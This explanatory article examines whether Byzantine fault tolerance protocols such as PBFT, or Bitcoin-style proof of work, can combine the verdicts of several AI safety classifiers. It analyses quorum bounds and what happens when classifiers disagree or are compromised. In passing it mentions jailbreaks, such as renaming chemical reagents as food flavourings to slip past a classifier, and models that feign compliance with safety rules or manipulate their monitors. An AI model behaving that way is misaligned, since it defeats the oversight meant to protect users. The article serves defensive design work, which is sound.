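# Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proof of Work as Ways to Combine the Verdicts of AI Safety Classifiers

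## What is being combined, and why would anyone use a consensus protocol for it?

A safety classifier is a model trained to predict whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful. Companies place such classifiers around their large language models to keep them from helping with, for example, weapons or malware. Every classifier makes mistakes, so an operator may run several on the same input, and then needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision to allow or block it. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a group of computers can agree on one answer when some of them are broken or hostile, which looks like a similar problem. Byzantine fault tolerance addresses it for a fixed group of known machines, and proof of work, the mechanism behind Bitcoin, addresses it for open networks that anyone may join. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach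 towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI models side by side and using a Byzantine protocol to determine the output.

### What a safety classifier reads and returns

Classifiers differ in what they take as input. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads only the user's request and judges it before the main model starts to answer. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small open model with 3 billion parameters that accepts a request, an answer, both together, or an image. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved to "exchange" classifiers, which check the answer alongside the request as the model writes the answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models run on every request and also cover files, memory and web search results.

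A classifier that reads only the request or only the answer can miss attacks and block safe exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions attackers who got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), testers found 0.009 serious bypasses per thousand attempts with an exchange classifier, compared with 0.019 with the older pair of separate request and answer classifiers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that classifiers that saw only the request blocked more safe exchanges than unsafe ones, even after further training on the study's own data.

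Most classifiers compute a score first and derive the judgment from it. Shieldstral receives a yes/no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. If *y* and *n* are the raw values the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no", the score is

s = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + exp(*n*)),

a number between 0 and 1. The classifier then compares *s* with a threshold of 0.5, the point at which the two words are equally likely.

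Operators choose the threshold, the score at which a request is blocked. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a default of 0.25 for its own classifier. Lowering it to 0.03 would block more requests, including harmless ones, while raising it to 0.50 would let more harmful ones through. Cunningham and colleagues first decided what share of ordinary traffic they were willing to refuse, 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then chose the threshold that produced that figure. A score of 0.4 can therefore mean "block" in one system and "allow" in another, so comparing raw scores across classifiers makes little sense without knowing each operator's threshold.

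A verdict here is one classifier's output on one input, reduced to allow or block. This reduction hides where the classifier draws the line between the two. The classifier in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. On one set of test prompts, the largest model's F1 score (a measure that rewards catching harmful inputs and penalizes needless blocks) was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, it was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, evidently because the people who labeled the two sets drew the line in different places. The model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies a policy that the operator writes. Two classifiers can therefore return opposite verdicts because they enforce different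 rules, even when both are working correctly. A scheme that treats disagreement as a sign of a fault must first ensure that all the classifiers apply the same policy.

### Misses, false alarms and the k-of-n rule

A miss is a harmful input that a classifier or a whole system allows, and a false alarm is a harmless input that it blocks. A miss does not always lead to harm, since the main model may still refuse. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if the safeguard allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful content.

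Operators weigh the two errors according to the stakes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost everything in the field, and accepted the false alarms because a miss could help someone build a weapon. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Retraining like this can reduce false alarms without a matching rise in misses, whereas changing only the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other.

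Measured error rates can be high. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open classifiers on 13 public datasets that include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in documents. Averaged over the datasets, false alarm rates were 6% to 10% and miss rates were 46% to 59%. These inputs are hard, and some are of a kind that content classifiers were not mainly built to catch. A classifier's error rate varies with the inputs it receives. The Qwen classifier missed 46% here, but reached an F1 score of 100 on one older set of harmful prompts in its makers' own tests.

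With several classifiers, a component called the aggregator must combine their verdicts into a single decision to allow or block the input. The simplest aggregator applies a k-of-n rule, which blocks an input if at least *k* of the *n* classifiers return "block". Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, each return "block" at a score of 0.5 or more. The scores below are invented.

| Input | Scores of A, B, C | Votes to block | 1-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
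|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for malware, in a rare language | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 2 | blocks | blocks | miss |
| Request for malware, posed as a riddle | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | blocks | miss | miss |
| Nurse's question about an overdose | 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 1 | false alarm | allows | allows |

The 1-of-3 rule blocks both harmful requests, but also the nurse's question. The 2-of-3 rule allows the nurse's question, but also the riddle. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a harmful request gets through if any one classifier fails to flag it. No choice of *k* separates the riddle from the nurse's question, because each gets one vote to block and two to allow. Changing the thresholds can separate them. If the operator lowers B's threshold to 0.3, B flags the riddle too and the 2-of-3 rule blocks it, while the nurse still gets an answer. However, B will raise more false alarms on other questions.

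An aggregator doesn't have to count votes. Anthropic's production system screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a larger classifier. During one month of use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Developers therefore already combine classifiers without a consensus protocol. A protocol becomes attractive to someone who worries that a component may be not just inaccurate but controlled by an attacker, or that it may behave differently depending on who is observing it.

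### The generals and the miners

In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, put that worry into a story. Several generals have surrounded a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some of them are traitors. If each general reported one honest opinion to everybody, all could take a majority vote and reach the same result. A traitor, however, can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat", so that the loyal generals count different votes and act differently. A Byzantine fault is a fault of this unrestricted kind, in which a component may do anything at all, including sending different messages to different parties. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group to agree correctly in spite of a limited number of such faults. The loyal generals should also avoid a bad plan, but Lamport and colleagues declined to define one, and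 remarked that if a few traitors can tip the vote then the loyal generals were almost evenly split and neither choice could be called bad. That is reasonable for generals who are pooling opinions. It is less comfortable for a safety decision, where a request for a nerve agent remains harmful however evenly the classifiers split. (The generals were at first Albanian. Lamport later recalled that a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians who might object.)

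Proof of work addresses a different problem. The generals know how many they are, but on the open internet one person can pose as thousands of participants and outvote everyone else, which is called a Sybil attack. In 2008 the pseudonymous Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, designed a digital currency whose participants must agree on the order of payments without any list of members. To add a block of payments to the shared record, a computer has to find a number that makes the block's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, begin with a set number of zero bits. The only way to find it is to try one number after another, and each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but anyone can check a solution with a single computation. Participants accept the chain of blocks with the most work in it. Nakamoto called this "one-CPU-one-vote" because influence depends on computing power, so inventing extra identities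 gains nothing. Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin Paper Errata and Details* points out that this vote settles the order of transactions, not the rules of the system.

### The proposal of deVadoss and Artzt

deVadoss works for a blockchain industry body and Artzt is a lawyer at Deutsche Bank. Their starting point is distrust of any single model. Attackers get around refusals with crafted prompts, formal verification does not scale to large models, and some models have feigned compliance with their safety rules. A second model that watches the first is open to manipulation by it. In a shorter article for a legal journal, Artzt and deVadoss, in *AI safety*, dismiss "futile attempts to shoe-horn safety into a single AI model" and recommend a group of models from different vendors.

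The longer paper describes how such a group would work. To tolerate *f* faulty models, the operator runs at least 3*f* + 1 models in total, so tolerating one fault takes four models. All receive the same input, and each runs in isolation so that a corrupted model can affect the outcome only through its vote. Free-form answers are hard to compare, so the designer may first reduce them to a common set of options, such as classification labels. Safety classifiers already have such a set in allow and block. The models then run a protocol in the style of PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, an algorithm from 1999). One model proposes an output, the others exchange confirmations, and the group commits once 2*f* + 1 models agree, which is three out of four when *f* is one. If too few models agree, another model becomes the proposer. A supervisor tracks which models disagree with each other,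 and restarts, replaces or isolates a model that the others outvote too often.

deVadoss and Artzt insist on diversity. The models should differ in architecture and training data, and preferably in hardware and vendor too. Their precedent is the Space Shuttle, which flew with four identical flight computers that could vote out a dissenter. All four ran the same software, so one programming error could have disabled them together, and NASA added a fifth computer with independently written code as a backup.

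The example for AI assistants is looser than the scheme. Three instances of a model each write an answer, and if one answer contains something disallowed that the other two avoided, the system flags that instance and relies on the others. But the scheme's own formula requires four instances to tolerate a single fault, and instances of one model with slightly different training or prompts provide only weak diversity.

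The rule for isolating dissenters may remove the one classifier that was right, a drawback the paper does not spell out. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge, in discussing how many votes an alarm should need, that a majority rule can overlook a hazard that only one specialized model detects. A classifier that is unusually good at detecting one type of attack will be in the minority whenever that attack arrives, and a supervisor with only the vote counts cannot distinguish it from a broken one.

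The paper acknowledges that tolerating one fault takes up to four times the computation and that several rounds of messages delay every decision. How much the extra computation matters depends on the classifier. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, so four sets of that size would have nearly doubled that cost. Its newer system adds about 1%, so four would add only about 4%. The paper also notes that the protocol is complicated software that can have bugs of its own, that maintaining several different models is a heavy burden on a development team, and that sending the same personal data to every model is hard to reconcile with the European rule that organizations should process no more of it than they need.

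deVadoss and Artzt write that the guarantee fails if a single flaw affects more than *f* models at once. They also warn that if most of the models share a bias or a badly chosen objective, they can "consistently agree on a bad decision", which the protocol will then carry out. Their remedy for shared flaws is to use diverse models, but they list how to automatically produce models with unrelated errors as an open research question. The paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how often diverse models err together or whether a group of four makes fewer mistakes than its best member.

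For safety classifiers, the proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that most classifiers are right on any given input. With four classifiers and one tolerated fault, at least three must be right. Faulkner and colleagues found miss rates of around one half on attack data, which makes this assumption doubtful for the inputs that matter most. The second assumption is that the classifiers' failures are unrelated. Byzantine agreement does not itself require this, because its guarantees depend only on the number of faults, whatever their causes. But an operator who expects that number to stay at or below *f* is assuming that one classifier's mistake does not make another's more likely.

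## What does Byzantine agreement guarantee about a verdict?

The theorems behind the proposal come from *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which considers *n* processors that communicate only by messages between pairs. Each holds a private value, such as a clock reading. Up to *f* of them are faulty, and nobody knows which. Every non-faulty processor must end up with the same list of *n* values, and the entry for each non-faulty processor must be the value it really holds. The entry for a faulty processor may be anything, provided that it is the same in every non-faulty processor's list. Non-faulty processors that then apply the same function to their lists get the same result. If the values are verdicts and the function is a k-of-n rule, they all reach the same decision to allow or block.

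The literature often calls non-faulty parties honest and faulty ones traitors. An honest classifier runs the code its operator installed and sends the same verdict to everybody, but that verdict can still be wrong.

### Agreement, termination and validity

*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the modern definition of Byzantine agreement. Termination means that every honest party eventually decides, and agreement means that no two honest parties decide differently. A group that always decides "block" satisfies both, so the definition also needs validity, which ties the decision to what the honest parties proposed. Under strong validity, the usual form, if all honest parties propose the same value, they can decide only that value. Weak validity requires this only when no party is faulty, so a single fault removes the requirement.

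Both forms of validity concern whether the decision matches the honest parties' proposals, not whether it is correct. If three honest classifiers all miss a request for a nerve agent, strong validity requires the group to allow it.

### Why three parties cannot cope with one traitor

Lamport, in a later note on the paper, wrote that before 1980 people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The counterexample is short. Suppose classifiers A, B and C have no central aggregator, and A and B must each record C's verdict. C sends "block" to A. B then reports to A that C sent it "allow". Two explanations fit these messages:

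- C is honest and B is lying about what it received. A must then record "block", because the list has to show the true verdict of every honest party.
- C is the traitor and sent different verdicts to A and B. B's report is accurate.

A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must record "block" as C's verdict in both. B receives "allow" from C, while A reports that C sent "block", so by the same reasoning B must record "allow" as C's verdict. The two honest classifiers therefore hold different lists when C is the traitor. If A's own verdict is "block" and B's is "allow", a 2-of-3 rule makes A block the request and B allow it.

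Further rounds of messages do not help, as Pease and colleagues proved. Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups. Suppose some protocol could handle *f* traitors among 3*f* parties. Three parties could then run it by each simulating a third of the group. One traitor among the three would control at most *f* simulated parties, which the protocol can handle, and the three would have solved a problem that has no solution. Hence *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. (Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like the three-party one, and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.)

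Four parties are enough to tolerate one traitor. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues, each party first sends its verdict to the others, then relays the verdicts it received. If C is the traitor, it might send "block" to A and D but "allow" to B. After the second round, A, B and D each hold two reports that C's verdict was "block" and one that it was "allow", so all three record the majority, "block". If B is the traitor instead, it can corrupt only one of the three reports that A and D each hold, so the majority is still C's true verdict. If no two reports agree, each party records a default. The procedure needs *f* + 1 rounds to tolerate *f* traitors.

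### What signatures change

C can send conflicting verdicts without being identified as the traitor because B cannot prove what C sent. Digital signatures provide that proof. If C signs "block" for A and "allow" for B, then A and B can exchange the two messages, and each will hold contradictory verdicts that only C could have signed. Both can then apply a fixed rule, such as treating contradictory verdicts as "block", so three parties are enough to tolerate one traitor.

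With signatures, the honest parties can agree on the list however many traitors there are, but they may still be unable to reach a valid decision from it. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) gives a short proof that strong validity still requires *n* to be greater than 2*f*. Suppose *f* parties propose 0, the other *f* propose 1, and only one of the two groups is honest. The decision must match the honest group's proposal, but the messages don't show which group is honest.

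This gain depends on timing. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (2024) gives the limits as *f* below *n*/2 when messages arrive within a known time, and *f* below *n*/3 when they may not. Without a time limit, nobody can distinguish a traitor that stays silent from an honest party on a slow connection. Some designers have tried to avoid needing 3*f* + 1 parties by adding small trusted hardware components that stop a machine from sending conflicting statements. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) examines this approach. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither non-equivocation nor transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) explains that paper's theorem that, on a network without time limits, neither such hardware nor transferable proofs alone can reduce the required number of parties below 3*f* + 1.

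Civit and colleagues studied networks that are unreliable for an unknown period and then become reliable. They proved that if a protocol must tolerate *f* traitors among 3*f* or fewer parties, it can meet a validity condition only if some fixed answer is always acceptable under that condition. For example, if three classifiers on such a network must tolerate one traitor, any validity condition they can meet could also be met by always giving the same verdict, such as "block".

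### How PBFT works

PBFT, the protocol that deVadoss and Artzt recommend, keeps copies of a service on 3*f* + 1 computers called replicas. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a shared file system with it. One replica, the primary, leads, and the others are backups. With four replicas and one tolerated fault, a request passes through these steps:

1. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary gives the client's request a sequence number and sends the number to the backups with a hash of the request. A backup accepts if the signatures are correct and it has not already accepted a different request under that number.
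2. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepted sends a message to that effect to all the others. A replica treats the request as prepared when it holds the primary's message and matching messages from 2*f* = 2 backups, so that three of the four replicas support the same number for the same request.
3. In the commit phase, each replica for which the request is prepared announces this to the rest. When a replica holds 2*f* + 1 = 3 matching announcements, its own included, it executes the request, after all requests with lower numbers.
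4. Each replica sends its result to the client, which accepts a result once *f* + 1 = 2 replicas have returned it. At least one of those two is honest.

Three replicas are required because any two quorums of three drawn from four replicas share at least two members. Suppose three replicas support request X as number 7. For a different request Y to become number 7, three replicas would have to support Y. At most one of the two or more replicas in both quorums is faulty, so an honest replica would have had to support both X and Y, which the rules forbid. In general, two quorums of 2*f* + 1 among 3*f* + 1 replicas share at least *f* + 1 members.

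The quorum has to grow with the number of models. deVadoss and Artzt discuss five models with one tolerated fault, and suggest acting once three or four have approved. Two groups of three drawn from five may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one, so only the threshold of four is safe.

The commit phase prevents a new primary from reusing an executed request's number for a different request. MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 22* (2024) explains that a replica that executed a request straight after the prepare phase might be the only one with evidence that the request was prepared. A new primary could then give the same number to another request. After the commit phase, at least *f* + 1 honest replicas hold this evidence. A new primary must collect reports from 2*f* + 1 replicas before it starts, so at least one report includes the evidence. Backups replace a primary when a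 request takes too long to execute. A slow network can therefore delay PBFT, but it cannot make two honest replicas execute different requests under one number.

This messaging takes little time compared with running a language model. On 1990s workstations, an empty request took 3.35 milliseconds with four replicas and 0.82 milliseconds on a single server.

### Four classifiers that disagree

PBFT uses quorums to agree on the order of requests, but each replica computes the answer for itself. Castro and Liskov require the replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so any honest reply gives the result that all honest replicas would return. Lamport and colleagues had already noted that majority voting for reliability also assumes that all nonfaulty processors produce the same output.

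Byzantine agreement guarantees the honest classifiers' verdict only when they all start with the same one, and classifiers from different vendors may not. Suppose four of them receive a harmful request, and the operator wants to tolerate one traitor. A and B are honest and return "block". C is honest but mistaken and returns "allow". D is the traitor and also returns "allow".

Under PBFT's rule, the client accepts two matching replies. A and B supply two for "block", and C and D supply two for "allow", so the decision depends on which pair arrives first. Each pair includes an honest classifier, but that doesn't show what the other honest classifiers returned. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) points out that, with only two possible values, strong validity amounts to requiring that the decision be the input of some honest party. Both "block" and "allow" meet this requirement,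 so validity doesn't determine which one the client should accept.

deVadoss and Artzt ask for more, namely that 2*f* + 1 = 3 models agree on the output itself. Here neither verdict has three votes. What happens next depends on when a model confirms a proposal, which their description leaves open. If a model confirms only a proposal that matches its own verdict, then every proposal fails, whichever model makes it, for as long as D withholds its vote from A and B. If a model confirms any properly formed proposal, as PBFT's backups do, the proposer's verdict wins. D could then propose "allow" and have it accepted even if A, B and C had all returned "block", which violates strong validity. Their statement that "agreement on a correct outcome" is certain when most modules are correct therefore needs a rule for checking proposals, as well as enough modules that are right about the request in question.

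Castro and Liskov provided for values on which honest replicas differ, such as the time at which a file last changed. The primary collects proposed values from 2*f* + 1 replicas, the group agrees on that collection, and every replica computes the same function of it, for instance the median. This works well for clock readings because the honest values are close together. For verdicts, the median of three is the majority, and the result depends on whose votes the primary includes. The votes of A, B and C give "block", while those of A, C and D give "allow". An honest primary may take whichever votes arrive first, but a traitorous one can choose votes that produce the verdict it wants.

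Waiting for the fourth vote doesn't solve the problem on a network without time limits, because the vote may never arrive. *Privocracy* (2026), a protocol for online voting, has the same limit, and guarantees that a tally includes the votes of at least *n* − 2*f* honest participants, which here means two of the three. If all the honest participants vote the same way, they win. When votes have equal weight, the traitors can never decide the result by themselves, because every tally includes at least *f* + 1 honest votes. In the example, D can decide the verdict only because C makes a mistake.

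Another approach is to filter out disagreement. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) presents Sieve, a protocol for programs that are usually deterministic but occasionally give diverging results. All replicas run the operation and then compare outputs. If a few outputs diverge, Sieve discards them, and if too many do, it discards the whole operation. This makes sense when outputs diverge because of accidents of timing. With classifiers, however, the minority output may be the only correct one, and discarding the operation leaves a user's request without a decision.

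### Stronger conditions and their price

*Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires the outcome to be the value that the largest number of honest parties proposed. The paper proves that no protocol can guarantee this unless the leading value is ahead of the runner-up by more than *f* honest votes. Otherwise the *f* traitors can all vote for the runner-up and erase the lead. In the example, the honest parties favor "block" by two votes to one and there is one traitor. The lead of one vote is not more than *f*, so no protocol can guarantee "block".

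For two options, let *b* be the number of honest parties in the minority. Xu and colleagues' protocol works if *n* is greater than both 3*f* and 2*f* + 2*b*. They also offer a stricter version, in which a party supports a value only if that value leads by more than *f* among the votes it received. It never returns the wrong winner, but it may return nothing, and a decision is certain only if *n* exceeds 3*f* + 2*b*. With one traitor, the smallest groups are:

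| Honest classifiers in the minority | Protocol with voting validity | Stricter version, certain to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |

An operator does not know *b* in advance, and it changes from one request to the next. Five classifiers satisfy the condition when the four honest ones split four to zero or three to one, but not when they split two to two. The guarantee is therefore weakest on ambiguous requests, where an operator would most want it.

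The stricter version still suggests a simple rule for operators, which is to treat "no decision" as "block". With four classifiers and one tolerated traitor, a request then passes only if "allow" leads by at least two votes, which takes three votes out of four. This is the 2-of-4 rule, and it blocks the harmful request in the example. However, one traitor and one mistaken classifier can together block a harmless request.

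Using more than two labels requires more classifiers to tolerate the same number of faulty ones. *Validated Strong Consensus Protocol for Asynchronous Vote-based Blockchains* (2024) states that when the chosen value must come from an honest party and there are *m* possible values, at most *f* = (*n* − 1)/(*m* + 1) of *n* parties can be faulty on a network with no limit on message delays. With two labels, allow and block, this gives the usual minimum of 3*f* + 1 classifiers. With three labels, as in Qwen3Guard, tolerating one faulty classifier takes five in total.

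Classifiers can agree on a score instead of a verdict, which removes the need to count verdicts, but the guarantee can still permit either decision when honest classifiers disagree. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) describes one condition that requires the agreed score to lie between the lowest and highest honest scores, and a stronger one that requires it to lie close to the honest median. If the honest scores run from 0.3 to 0.8 and the system blocks at 0.5, the first condition permits either decision.

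### One trusted aggregator

Much of a Byzantine agreement protocol exists because D can send different verdicts to different parties, which must then compare what they received. A company that runs all its classifiers behind one service does not have this problem, because a single aggregator reads each classifier's verdict once and issues the decision. D can still return the wrong verdict, but it sends it only to the aggregator, which counts it as one vote.

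If every honest classifier is right, a plain majority vote among *n* classifiers tolerates any number *f* of Byzantine classifiers below *n*/2. With 2*f* + 1 classifiers, the aggregator waits for *f* + 1 matching votes. The *f* Byzantine classifiers cannot produce that many votes for the wrong verdict, and the *f* + 1 honest ones will eventually produce them for the right one. This works without signatures relayed between classifiers or a limit on delays, but the aggregator must know which classifier sent each vote.

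| Classifiers | Traitors tolerated with a trusted aggregator | Traitors tolerated under the 3*f* + 1 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

A wrong vote from an honest classifier does as much harm as one from a traitor. If *e* honest classifiers are wrong about a request, a majority vote is right only when *f* + *e* is below *n*/2. When the honest majority is right, *e* equals *b*, and the condition becomes *n* > 2*f* + 2*b*, the bound of Xu and colleagues. So even a protocol built to respect the honest majority tolerates no more wrong votes than a single aggregator that counts all the votes. That aggregator has to wait for every vote or set a deadline, and it needs a default for classifiers that do not answer.

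Storage systems cannot use 2*f* + 1 replicas in this way because an honest replica may miss an update, but this problem mostly does not apply to classifiers. In an example from MIT's lecture, a teacher changes a student's grade in a file from A to B, but one of the two honest servers misses the update. When someone later reads the file, that server and the faulty one both return A, and the reader accepts A because two replies match. A classifier that judges each request on its own has no earlier update to miss. If its judgment depends on the user's previous messages, the operator can send those with the request so that every classifier works from the same record.

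The aggregator must be the only component that collects the classifiers' votes, and other components should act on its decision. If the component that releases answers and the one that suspends accounts each queried D separately, D could return "allow" to the first and "block" to the second. Lamport and colleagues describe a hardware version of this problem, in which several processors read the same wire and a marginal voltage registers as 0 in some and 1 in others.

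### When an operator still needs a full protocol

Suppose several AI companies want to decide jointly whether to bar a suspected attacker. Each runs its own classifier, and they do not trust any single company to count the votes. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes a method that suits them better than PBFT's matching replies. Each party sends its value through a Byzantine broadcast, a protocol that gives all honest recipients the same value even if the sender is a traitor. The honest parties then hold the same list and pick the most frequent value. The companies could instead apply a k-of-n rule to the list. Either way, they would reach the same decision, although the limits on wrong votes would remain. Unlike proof of work, this method requires a fixed membership.

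The other case is an aggregator too important to run on one machine. If machines might only stop working, 2*f* + 1 copies are enough, but the operator needs 3*f* + 1 if an attacker might take over a copy. Counting votes is deterministic, so PBFT suits this task much better than it suits the classifiers. Each signed verdict can enter the protocol as a request, and every honest copy then processes the same verdicts in the same order. The voting deadline must also enter as a request, because the copies' clocks differ and one might otherwise close the vote before another.

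The copies of the aggregator can be small programs that need little compute, and adding more of them doesn't require more classifiers. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) made this split for ordinary services. In its design, 3*f* + 1 machines agree on the order of requests, but only 2*g* + 1 execute them, where *g* is the number of faulty executing machines that the system tolerates. An operator could similarly run four vote counters and three classifiers. The 2*g* + 1 figure depends on all the correct executing machines returning the same reply, which PBFT also requires.

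An AI company that replicates its aggregator must still trust the component that releases the answer to the user. That component must check that *f* + 1 copies of the aggregator returned "allow". In ordinary replicated services, as Yin and colleagues note, designers have the client do this check so that it does not become a new single point of failure. An AI company cannot rely on the client if the client is the user whose request it may want to block. It has to run the check on its own server, and an attacker who controls that server can release the answer regardless of what the aggregators decided.

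### Castro and Liskov's assumption of independent failures

Castro and Liskov write, "We assume independent node failures." They add that this assumption will not hold against malicious attacks unless the operator takes precautions. Each replica should have its own implementation of the service, operating system, root password, and administrator. They suggest buying operating systems from different vendors or having different teams write versions of the program. MIT's lecture notes end with the same problem of why an attacker who can corrupt one server cannot corrupt them all.

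Castro and Liskov acknowledge in their conclusion that their approach "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas", though it can mask errors that occur independently at different replicas. They encountered one such bug while running their system, and the service continued to work correctly.

Diversity also makes privacy harder to protect. Every classifier sees the user's request, and PBFT does not stop a faulty replica from leaking what it sees. Yin and colleagues point out that using more replicas, or more varied ones, raises the chance that at least one has a weakness an attacker can exploit, and an attacker needs only one such replica to steal data. They propose a layer of filtering machines through which all output from the executing machines must pass.

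Giving classifiers separate passwords and administrators makes it harder for one intruder to take over several of them. It does not protect against blind spots that the classifiers share, or against an attacker who controls no classifier but writes a request that all of them misjudge.

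## What would proof of work add?

PBFT's quorums work only if the group has a fixed list of members, because an attacker could otherwise fill a quorum with fake members (a Sybil attack). Nakamoto's protocol needs no list because it counts computation instead of members. A company that runs its own panel of classifiers already has the list, so it doesn't need proof of work to prevent Sybil attacks. Proof of work would also weight the classifiers' votes by computation, which has nothing to do with their accuracy.

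### How Nakamoto's chain reaches agreement

The participants, called miners, keep a shared record of transactions. Nakamoto describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Users broadcast transactions, and each miner collects the new ones into a block. The block also contains the hash of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain.
2. Each miner tries one number after another until its block's hash begins with enough zero bits.
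3. The miner that succeeds broadcasts its block. The others check that every transaction in it is valid, and accept it by starting work on a next block that contains its hash.
4. If two miners succeed at almost the same time, the chain splits. Each miner works on the version it received first, and switches if the other version becomes longer.

The network adjusts the number of zero bits so that blocks arrive at a steady rate, about one every ten minutes in Bitcoin.

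An attacker who wants to reverse a payment has to redo the block that contains it and every block after it, while the honest miners keep extending the original chain. Suppose the attacker finds the next block with probability *q* and the honest miners find it with probability *p* = 1 − *q*. Let *a* be the chance that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. Either the attacker finds the next block and draws level, or the honest miners find it and the attacker has two blocks to make up, one after the other. So

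*a* = *q* + *pa*²,

which has the solutions 1 and *q*/*p*. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the chance is *q*/*p*, and the chance of making up *z* blocks is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

With a tenth of the computing power, an attacker who is five blocks behind catches up with probability (1/9)^5, or about 1 in 59,000. The real risk to someone who waits for five further blocks before trusting a payment is higher, because the attacker can work on a secret chain during the wait and may be less than five blocks behind at the end of it. Nakamoto's calculation allows for this and gives about 1 in 1,100. The wait needed to bring the risk below 0.1% grows quickly with the attacker's share:

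| Attacker's share of computing power | Further blocks to wait for | Time at ten minutes a block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 57 hours |

These figures assume an attacker who only tries to outrun the honest miners. An attacker could also try to split them so that they work on different chains. *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks* (Pass, Seeman and shelat, 2017) proved that the protocol withstands any strategy if the attacker has less than half of the computing power and the puzzle is hard enough for the network's delays. If blocks come too fast, honest miners waste effort on chains that others have already extended. If messages can take arbitrarily long, even an attacker with a small share of the computing power can hold back the honest miners' blocks until its own chain is longer. PBFT is safer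 in this respect because a slow network can only delay it.

In return, proof of work offers resistance to Sybil attacks. Nakamoto rejected the simpler scheme of one vote per internet address because anyone who could obtain many addresses would get many votes. Pass and colleagues cite a proof that the Sybil problem is fundamental to networks that anyone may join or leave, which they call "permissionless".

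### Putting a yes-or-no vote on the chain

In the November 2008 mailing-list message *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, Nakamoto presented the chain as a solution to the Byzantine generals' problem. In this version, the generals want to break into the king's wi-fi and need most of their computers to attack at the same time. Anyone may announce a time. Each general starts solving a puzzle that includes the first time he hears, and switches if a longer chain arrives with a different one. After two hours, a chain of 12 solutions shows that most of the computing power worked on the same time. Nakamoto remarks that the generals "don't particularly care when the attack will be", which again makes them different from a panel of safety classifiers, where the choice of verdict matters.

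*The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; first published in 2015) examines how well miners can use such a chain to vote on a single bit. In its model, an attacker controls *t* of *n* miners, all with equal computing power. The miners do not know *n* and cannot tell who sent a message. The paper requires agreement and validity "with overwhelming probability", meaning that the chance of failure becomes negligible as the protocol runs for longer. It analyzes three protocols.

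Nakamoto's suggestion is the simplest. Every block in a chain must carry the same bit, so the miner that finds the first block chooses the bit and everyone who extends the chain repeats it. If honest miners have most of the computing power, they all end up on one chain and agree. But suppose every honest miner starts with the verdict "block", and the attacker finds the first block and writes "allow" in it. The honest miners then switch to "allow" and extend the attacker's chain. An attacker with 10% of the computing power finds the first block about 10% of the time. Waiting longer doesn't help, because later blocks only repeat the first one. Validity therefore holds with overwhelming probability only against an attacker whose share of the computing power is negligible.

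In the second protocol, each miner keeps its own bit and writes it into every block it finds. After a fixed time, the miners ignore the newest part of the chain, on which they may still differ, and take the majority bit from an early stretch. The result is valid only if honest miners produced most of the blocks in that stretch.

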